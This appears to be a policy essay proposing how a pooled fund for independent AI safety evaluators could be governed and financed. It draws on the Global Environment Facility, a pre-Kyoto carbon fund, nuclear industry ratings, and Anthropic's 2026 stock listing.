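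Developing countries objected to the World Bank's dominance of the fund. They also complained that its four subjects (climate change, biodiversity, the ozone layer and international waters) were the donors' priorities, and that local communities had too little say in designing projects. In June 1991, 41 of these countries met in Beijing and asked for a separate Green Fund that would have equitable representation and also pay for work on problems such as soil loss and water pollution. ODI, a British development think tank, observed in 1993 that the calls for transparency and accountability were mainly about what the fund should cover and how it should choose what to pay for.

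The *Independent Evaluation of the Pilot Phase* (UNDP, UNEP and World Bank, 1994) agreed with much of this. It found the reasons for choosing the four subjects obscure and traced the choice to the World Bank and a few rich countries. It also found no clear strategy and little real cooperation between the three organisations. Haste had made these problems worse. Members authorised 80 per cent of the funding in time for the Rio environment summit in June 1992. According to Sjoberg, members received the first batch of projects, worth 36 per cent of the fund, in May 1991, seven months before the fund's scientific panel presented its first criteria for choosing projects.

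UNDP replied that a pilot was supposed to learn by doing, but in 1993 few projects were far enough along to judge their results. The pilot had started with narrow participation and had few results when its critics demanded changes. An AI fund that mostly gave two-year research grants would have the same problem, while one that also paid for tests of current models could show some results within months.

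The evaluation was less independent than its title suggests. Senior evaluation managers at the three organisations ran it and chose the staff, though members asked for an outside panel of seven experts to check it. It was still harshly critical, and campaign groups that had distrusted the fund broadly accepted it. This is mildly encouraging evidence that evaluators can criticise organisations they have close ties to. However, Sjoberg notes that members had already accepted many of the conclusions, so the evaluators were not taking a great risk.

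In March 1994 governments agreed on a permanent Global Environment Facility. Countries no longer had to pay to join, and 115 had given notice by July that they would take part, although only 26 had pledged money. A new secretariat answered to the members instead of the World Bank, though the Bank still housed it and remained the trustee. Rich countries wanted the secretariat's chief executive to chair the governing council, and developing countries wanted an elected member to do it, so the two now share the job. The council has 32 seats, 18 of them for groups of recipient countries.

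The GEF council looks for consensus first. If that fails, any council member can ask for a formal vote, and a proposal then needs the support of both 60 per cent of all member countries and countries that gave 60 per cent of all contributions (GEF, 2024). With 115 member countries, 69 had to agree, so the 26 that had pledged could not pass a proposal alone. Nor could the other 89, because they had supplied little or none of the money.

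When votes are weighted by contribution, the GEF counts everything a country has ever paid in, but not what it has only pledged. An AI fund should also exclude pledges until they are paid. Whether it should count all past payments is harder to judge. Suppose the ten-member fund has collected $100 million a year for three years, and in the fourth year a new donor gives $100 million on top of the usual amount. If only that year's money counts, the new donor has half the votes by contribution and a veto. If all four years count, it has 20 per cent and no veto. But cumulative counting also lets a contributor keep its influence after it stops paying. If one of the large members had stopped paying after the third year, and nobody new had joined, it would still have 29 per cent at the end of the fourth. Counting only the last three years of payments would be a reasonable compromise.

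Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, found that the GEF's council had not held a formal vote in ten years. The voting rule could still have mattered, because members who knew how a vote would go may have compromised on decisions that would pass. Members may also have avoided votes because the procedure is slow. A member must circulate a written motion at one meeting and wait for the next, and the council normally meets twice a year.

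Jakobeit also found that a vote alone didn't give developing countries much influence. Some of their representatives lacked the staff and technical knowledge to argue about projects, and much is decided before a vote, when somebody defines the problem and sets the agenda.

The new rule also couldn't control how much countries gave. Talks in Cartagena in December 1993 broke down after France rejected concessions on the council's seats and chair, and France warned that it might reduce its contribution. It eventually pledged $143 million, but soon afterwards set up its own fund for the same purpose, which it fully controlled. The United States, which had refused to pay into the pilot's core fund, made the largest pledge in 1994, $430 million. Sharing power weakened the enthusiasm of France, the GEF's founder, but total pledges still came to $2 billion, about twice the size of the pilot.

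### What makes an evaluator independent

Fair voting helps less if the board and the evaluators it pays all depend on the same people. Evaluators have tried to define independence for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture. The letter's signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

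The signatories want frontier developers to use evaluators that they do not own, govern or have other significant business with. Evaluators should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, keep full control over what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work at the company, and be able to speak directly to its board.

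Evaluators would publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

These conditions would still allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, whatever the findings. But the developer could hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, so the evaluator's independence depends largely on the demand for secure funding. A pooled fund is an obvious way to meet that demand, although the letter doesn't specify a mechanism.

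Several signatories run non-profit evaluators and would gain if the rule on other business excluded consulting firms such as Accenture. The rule may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to let someone without a stake in the market write the binding version.

Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the forum's claim to independence on 28 November in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

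Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and charities funded by oil investors had set up the organisations that inspected them. He expects the reply that particular donors have given away their shares or that particular employees have changed their minds, but his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it.

Evaluators do have safeguards. METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they work inside, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. METR's published conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in criticizing METR, requires staff to write down any conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

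These safeguards are much better at limiting a developer's direct influence than at answering Bak-Coleman. An evaluator can refuse OpenAI's money and still depend on a donor whose fortune is in AI shares. Editorial control protects what an evaluator writes, but the evaluator's funders may already have influenced which questions it asks. When an evaluator applies its own conflict-of-interest test, it is guessing how outsiders would react.

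Bak-Coleman shows connections between people and organisations, but he doesn't identify a finding that anyone softened because of them. He built his network chart with a lot of help from AI and asks readers to report errors. The connections differ in importance. Dattani's roles link two evaluators, which matters mainly if one has to check the other's work, while Hedley has worked at a developer that evaluators assess. In such a small field, a fund that excluded everyone with a past connection would have trouble finding people who understand the models.

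### What pooling fixes and what it leaves

Pooling is most useful for reducing an evaluator's dependence on one payer. Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from one developer, which could end the contract. If a fund provides the $6 million instead, and no contributor supplies more than 15 per cent of the fund, the evaluator loses at most $900,000 when that developer leaves, assuming the fund spreads the cut evenly. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a set of rules that included payment from a central pool. But pooling leaves the evaluator reliant on the fund for 60 per cent of its income, so the fund's board needs limits on its power to retaliate against the evaluator.

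A limit on each contributor's share doesn't stop contributors with the same source of wealth from together providing most of the money. If ten foundations each gave $10 million, and six of them had their fortunes in the same developer's shares, none would exceed a limit of 15 per cent, yet $60 million of the $100 million would come from foundations that gain when that developer does well. The fund could treat the six as one contributor and apply the limit to their total, but it could then accept only about $7 million of their $60 million alongside the other four foundations' $40 million.

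Refusing the money would make the fund more independent of these donors, but it would lose more than half its budget and be much less useful. It could instead accept the $60 million and cap the six foundations' combined share of the votes allocated by contribution at 15 per cent. It should also ask for the money in cash and in advance, so that donors can't threaten to withhold the next payment. These terms would weaken the donors' control, but critics could still fairly point out where the money came from unless public money made up a larger share of the fund.

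Pooling may make a narrow research agenda narrower. Ten donors who choose separately will probably back a few projects that the others think are a waste of time. A common board has to agree, and if its members share the same view of AI risk, nobody funds projects that don't fit it. The GEF pilot had this problem when its founders chose its four subjects before most developing countries had joined. An AI fund could reserve a fifth of its grant money for a second panel, chosen by people outside the contributors' circle, to fund frontier safety work that the main panel had overlooked or rejected.

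### Rules the founders could write now

The founders could put rules on seats, conflicts of interest, publication and appeals into the first contribution agreements, without waiting for a treaty. A board of twelve would be large enough, with five seats for contributing governments, two for philanthropic donors, three for states without a frontier developer, whether or not they contribute, and two for public-interest groups. Each group should choose its own representatives, as groups of countries do in the Global Environment Facility (GEF), because contributors would choose critics who were unlikely to oppose them. The fund should also pay for a technical adviser for each of the three states without a frontier developer. At $150,000 per adviser, this would cost $450,000 a year, or 0.45% of a $100 million budget.

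Developers would have no seats, and their money would not count in the vote. If they gave $60 million of the $100 million, a proposal would need support from contributors who gave $24 million, which is 60 per cent of the remaining $40 million. Some developers may refuse to pay on these terms, but others might accept them. OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project and says it did not influence how the project chose its grants.

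A proposal would also need the votes of eight of the twelve members, so the seven contributors could not pass one alone, and the other five could block one by voting together. The board should use this double majority for the annual budget, the research priorities and changes to the rules. A panel of specialists should choose individual grants within those priorities, so that urgent tests don't have to wait for diplomatic negotiations.

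The GEF council's rules of procedure don't cover when members should step aside from a decision because of a personal interest, and an AI fund needs a rule on this. Anybody who works for a frontier developer, holds its shares or is negotiating for a job there should not sit on the board or the panel. People who worked for a developer or received its money in the past three years could serve, but would step aside from decisions about that developer and its direct competitors. A person whose only link to an applicant is a shared donor would disclose it. An outside ethics officer should settle doubtful cases, using something like METR's test, so that members don't judge their own conflicts.

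Recusal should cover setting priorities as well as the final vote, which would close the gap in the Alignment Project's rules for advisers. Members who recuse themselves should also be excluded from the total used to calculate the required majority. If three of the twelve step aside, a proposal should need six votes from the remaining nine. If it still needed eight, each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against.

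The GEF publishes recordings of its council meetings and each country's votes. An AI fund could do the same, except when members discuss details that would help an attacker. The fund should publish every grant agreement, the reasons for the decision and the panel's declared interests. Evaluators should be free to publish their findings within, say, 60 days. A developer could add its reply and request redactions on the grounds allowed by the forum's letter, but neither the developer nor a contributor could stop publication.

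Rejected applicants should be able to appeal if somebody hid a conflict of interest, broke a rule or got an important fact wrong. They shouldn't be able to appeal just because they disagree with the panel's scientific judgement, or every close decision would have to be made twice. Three people from outside the fund who haven't recently received money from it could hear the case within 30 days and, if the complaint was justified, send the application to new assessors. The fund would need to hold back some money for applications that succeed on reassessment. In a $20 million round, a 5 per cent reserve would be $1 million.

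Evaluators need a separate right of appeal if the fund cuts their grant soon after they issue an unwelcome report. The trustee should keep paying them while the appeal panel reviews the cut, and the board should have to show that it had a reason other than the report.

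## What a common fund does to investor confidence

An evaluator can lower a developer's share price by publishing a damaging report. This has applied to Anthropic since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The offering closed the next day, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

Investors might accept or resent what a common fund costs the company they own. The fund might make accidents and future rules easier to predict, which would help investors even if it cost money. It might also reassure them without making any model safer. No study seems to have measured any of these effects for an AI safety fund, so the evidence has to come from Anthropic's listing, research on policy uncertainty, and older arrangements in carbon trading and nuclear power.

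### Whether investors accept the cost

Suppose a developer pays $50 million a year, the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected from one company under their 0.05 per cent rule. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an unaudited figure from its amended prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, the contribution would be about 0.07 per cent of annual revenue. It would have been 1.1 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.59 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A developer with a tenth of that 2025 revenue would have paid 11 per cent, so a flat fee would be much harder on small companies.

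Anthropic's shareholders would hardly notice the fee. The company's shares were worth about $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a permanent fee of $50 million a year would have a present cost of $500 million, or about 4 cents a share. By comparison, the share price fell by more than $14 between the opening and the close that day.

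Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the fund's yearly fee. If a new model would add 10 per cent to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and a fund's tests postponed its release by four weeks, the company would lose about $520 million of revenue, ten times the fee. The developer may lose nothing if the tests run while it is still preparing the release. Investors therefore have more reason to ask how long the tests take than how much the fund charges.

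Anthropic's listing gives some evidence that a safety mission doesn't deter investors. The company told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors still sought nearly seven times the shares on offer (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). They may still have applied a discount, because nobody can observe what they would have paid for the same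 company without the mission.

It is also unclear what safety costs the buyers thought they were accepting. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The article puts computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 but gives no separate figure for safety. Such a figure would be hard to define, because work that makes Claude more reliable can help both safety and sales.

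Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing downplayed Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, strong demand for the shares is weak evidence of how investors would react to an expensive delay. Public shareholders who dislike a delay or a contribution to the fund can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the co-founders, whose single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters.

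### Whether future rules become easier to predict

The prospectus also warned that AI laws are changing quickly and create uncertainty about what the company may develop and sell, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Economists have good evidence that this sort of uncertainty holds back investment in general. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), compared investment by American listed companies with an index of how often newspapers wrote about uncertain economic policy. When the index doubled, companies' investment rates fell by roughly 9 per cent on average, and by more where companies would have found it hard to resell what they had built.

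Bad economic news can both raise the index and cut investment. Gulen and Ion tried to remove this effect by subtracting the movements that the American index shared with Canada's, since the two economies share many shocks. The link between the index and lower investment remained, although this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

Uncertainty about future rules gives a company a reason to wait. Suppose a developer can build a $10 billion data centre that will be worth $13 billion under lenient rules and $8 billion under strict ones, and it thinks the two are equally likely. If it builds now, it gains $0.5 billion on average. If it waits until the rules are known and builds only if they are lenient, it gains $1.5 billion on average, minus any loss from starting late. It should therefore wait if the delay costs less than $1 billion. If a common fund's tests and published standards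 convince the developer that lenient rules are 90 per cent likely, the average gain is $2.5 billion from building now and $2.7 billion from waiting, before subtracting the loss from delay. It should then wait only if the delay costs less than $200 million.

Uncertain rules don't seem to have made frontier developers wait. Financial Express reported that by 30 September Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One likely reason is that a developer that starts late loses customers to its rivals. A fund that clarified future rules might therefore change little. If it did change investment, it would probably bring more data centres sooner, which a donor worried about the pace of AI development may not want to pay for.

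### A carbon fund that opened before Kyoto

Companies paid into the World Bank's Prototype Carbon Fund while the rules were still uncertain. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, let those countries meet part of their limits by paying for cuts elsewhere. The Bank opened the fund in April 2000, almost five years before the treaty entered into force. The contributors were six governments (Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) and 17 European and Japanese companies, including BP, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi and Tokyo Electric Power. The minimum contribution was $10 million for a government and $5 million for a company, and the fund grew to $180 million.

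The contributors wanted carbon credits. The fund bought emission cuts from projects such as hydroelectric plants and landfills that captured their methane, and gave each contributor credits in proportion to its payment. Contributors also learned early how to design such projects and measure their results, which would help them if the treaty took effect.

The companies' choice resembled a bet on the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company paid $5 million, and the fund spent a tenth of it on running costs and the rest on emission cuts at $4 a tonne. The company would get credits for 1.125 million tonnes. If the treaty took effect and credits sold for $10 a tonne, they would be worth $11.25 million. If the treaty failed and the credits were worthless, the company would have gained only experience. The payment therefore made financial sense if the company thought the treaty had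 at least a 44 per cent chance of taking effect.

That chance fell sharply in March 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty. The treaty could then take effect only if Russia ratified it, which Russia did in November 2004. Governments didn't settle the detailed rules for credits until late 2001, so the fund had to prepare its first projects partly by guesswork. The fund limited its losses by paying for most cuts only when projects delivered them, but it couldn't promise contributors that anyone would accept the credits.

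The credits weren't a safe asset even with a treaty in force. Companies could use credits of this kind in the European Union's carbon market, where they sold for more than €20 in 2008 and less than €1 by the end of 2012. Supply had grown, and Europe had restricted which credits it would accept. So the fund gave its contributors a stake in the future rules and some practice with them, but it could do very little to make those rules predictable. We also can't learn much about shareholders from the fund, because $5 million was too small to matter to BP's.

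The nearest equivalent to carbon credits that an AI fund could offer would be a government's promise that work done under the fund will count towards a later legal requirement. A developer could then tell its investors that its $50 million a year bought some protection against having to start again. The promise should cover an evaluator's accreditation or a test method rather than individual test results, because a pass from 2026 would be very weak evidence about a model released in 2029. Governments should be able to withdraw the promise if the method stops working.

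### How nuclear safety ratings reached insurers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect their plants. Members' dues pay for teams that visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO tells a plant's managers the rating and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives in private. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described this system in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, as a model that offshore drilling could adapt.

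The ratings also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer. It insures only INPO members and considers the ratings when setting premiums, so the operator of a badly run plant can pay more. The insurer has good reason to want honest ratings, because its members pay when a plant has an expensive accident. American law also makes them share liability to the public. If an accident's damage exceeds the first layer of insurance, every reactor's operator must help pay. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

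The system's record is mixed. In Rees' account, INPO spent years warning the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. The federal regulator closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped force out senior executives only after the shutdown, when INPO addressed it to the company's board. Private ratings and a possible rise in premiums had not been enough without a regulator that could shut the plant.

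AI developers have some of the same interest in one another's safety. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own precautions can't remove. But no law makes one developer pay for another's accident, and developers do not own a common insurer that would lose money on a dishonest rating. Insurers also have few past AI accidents on which to base premiums. An AI fund could still give insurers ratings, but reproducing the nuclear arrangement would take much more.

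Secrecy is the other difficulty with copying INPO. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plants will be candid, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold copies from a public-interest group. An insurer that sees the ratings can charge more for a bad one, while an ordinary shareholder learns only that the company is a member. An AI fund that published its evaluations would be more useful to shareholders, although developers might tell its evaluators less.

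### Reassurance that reduces no risk

Membership alone can raise a developer's value. Suppose investors think a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 billion, and they lower their estimate to 1 per cent when it joins a fund. The loss they expect each year falls by $1 billion, which makes the company worth about $10 billion more at the 10 per cent discount rate used above. If the true chance is still 2 per cent, the developer's $50 million annual fee has bought it cheaper capital, which it can use to build riskier models faster. A developer could use the unenforceable White House Accord in the same way without paying a fee.

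An investor who wants to know whether the fund is improving safety, and not just reassuring the market, should look at whether developers change what they do. The fund could report how often a finding led a developer to fix a model or postpone a release, and how many serious findings remained unresolved. Share prices would be a less reliable guide, because a price that doesn't move after a bad report may mean that investors expected the finding, or that they don't believe anybody will act on it.

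Once a developer is listed, an unpublished safety finding can also be inside information. An embedded evaluator who discovers a serious flaw and sells the developer's shares before the public hears about it would probably break the law. A contributor who sees the results early could be in the same position, so the fund should not offer early access as a reward for contributing. It should also ban its staff, board and evaluators from trading in developers' shares, and release market-moving findings to everyone at once, preferably when the exchange is closed. If a flaw puts people in immediate danger, the fund should issue the warning without waiting for the exchange to close.

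### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's own plan ties public spending to its share price. It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. At the first day's closing price, the fund's initial 5 per cent stake would have been worth about $64 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board can add 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value, measured from a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the plan in October.

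The wording allows very different outcomes. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic's value reaches $3.4 trillion. If each step is half the baseline, the company has passed four steps ($1.5, $2, $2.5 and $3 trillion), and the fund could own 13 per cent. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, it has passed three ($1.5, $2.25 and about $3.4 trillion), and the fund could own 11 per cent. The difference is worth $68 billion. The board could also decline to add anything.

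Very little of this money might go to frontier safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives help for workers displaced by AI as its main example. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, as of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Evaluators could qualify as non-profits, but METR, for one, takes no money from AI companies.

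Shares suit some of these purposes well. A retraining programme needs more money if AI companies grow and displace more workers, and in that case the shares would probably be worth more. The workers also have no influence over Anthropic's share price, whereas evaluators may have a good deal.

### Paying evaluators out of shares

Suppose a safety fund holds $1 billion of one developer's shares and spends 5 per cent of its assets, or $50 million, on evaluations each year. One of its evaluators reports that the developer's newest model can help people attack power grids, and the shares fall by 20 per cent. The finding costs the fund $200 million, enough to pay for four years of evaluations. Its managers would have a reason to choose easier tests next time, or to delay publishing, even if nobody at the developer asked them to.

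The fund could protect itself by selling the shares early, or the developer could pay in cash from the start. The table shows how each choice would affect the fund's evaluation budget after the same finding, if its other investments kept their value.

| How the developer pays | Assets after the finding | Yearly evaluation budget |
|---|---|---|
| In shares, and the fund keeps them all | $800 million | $40 million |
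| In shares, and the fund has already sold half | $900 million | $45 million |
| In shares, and the fund has already sold them all | $1 billion | $50 million |
| In fixed cash payments of $50 million a year | No endowment | $50 million |

The fund also needs protection against ordinary swings in share prices. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A fund whose shares were worth $1 billion at the opening would have had about $797 million at that close, without any bad safety finding.

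Early sale works best on a timetable the fund fixes in advance. If managers can choose the day, they may sell just before publishing a bad report, which would raise the problem of inside information again. A fund can sell $1 billion of Anthropic's shares fairly easily. The Public Benefit Fund's whole stake would be much harder to sell because it is worth $64 billion, more than three-quarters of the $81.3 billion that the record-breaking public offering raised before the underwriters bought extra shares. Existing holders will also be able to sell more of their shares in stages during 2027, which could push the price down while the fund is selling.

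Putting the proceeds into an index fund would not diversify them enough, because large technology companies make up much of the main American indexes. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 quickly. A finding that alarmed investors about all frontier models would hurt many companies in that index at once. A safety fund would do better with government bonds, or with shares in companies that neither build AI models nor supply the computing for them. It would miss some of the gains if AI companies did well, but its evaluators would have no financial reason to want them to.

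Fixed cash payments are the simplest remedy. Anthropic already committed a fixed sum of $200 million in July to outside research on AI's economic effects, according to its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Paying for five years of safety evaluations in advance, at $50 million a year, would cost $250 million, less than a day and a half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Advance payment would also prevent a developer from cutting off funding after a bad finding, which it could do if it paid yearly.

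The same terms would suit donors whose wealth is in AI shares. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and that these pledges, the Public Benefit Fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together direct about 20 per cent of the company's shares to public purposes. Any of these donors who wanted to support a common safety fund could sell their shares first and give the trustee cash.
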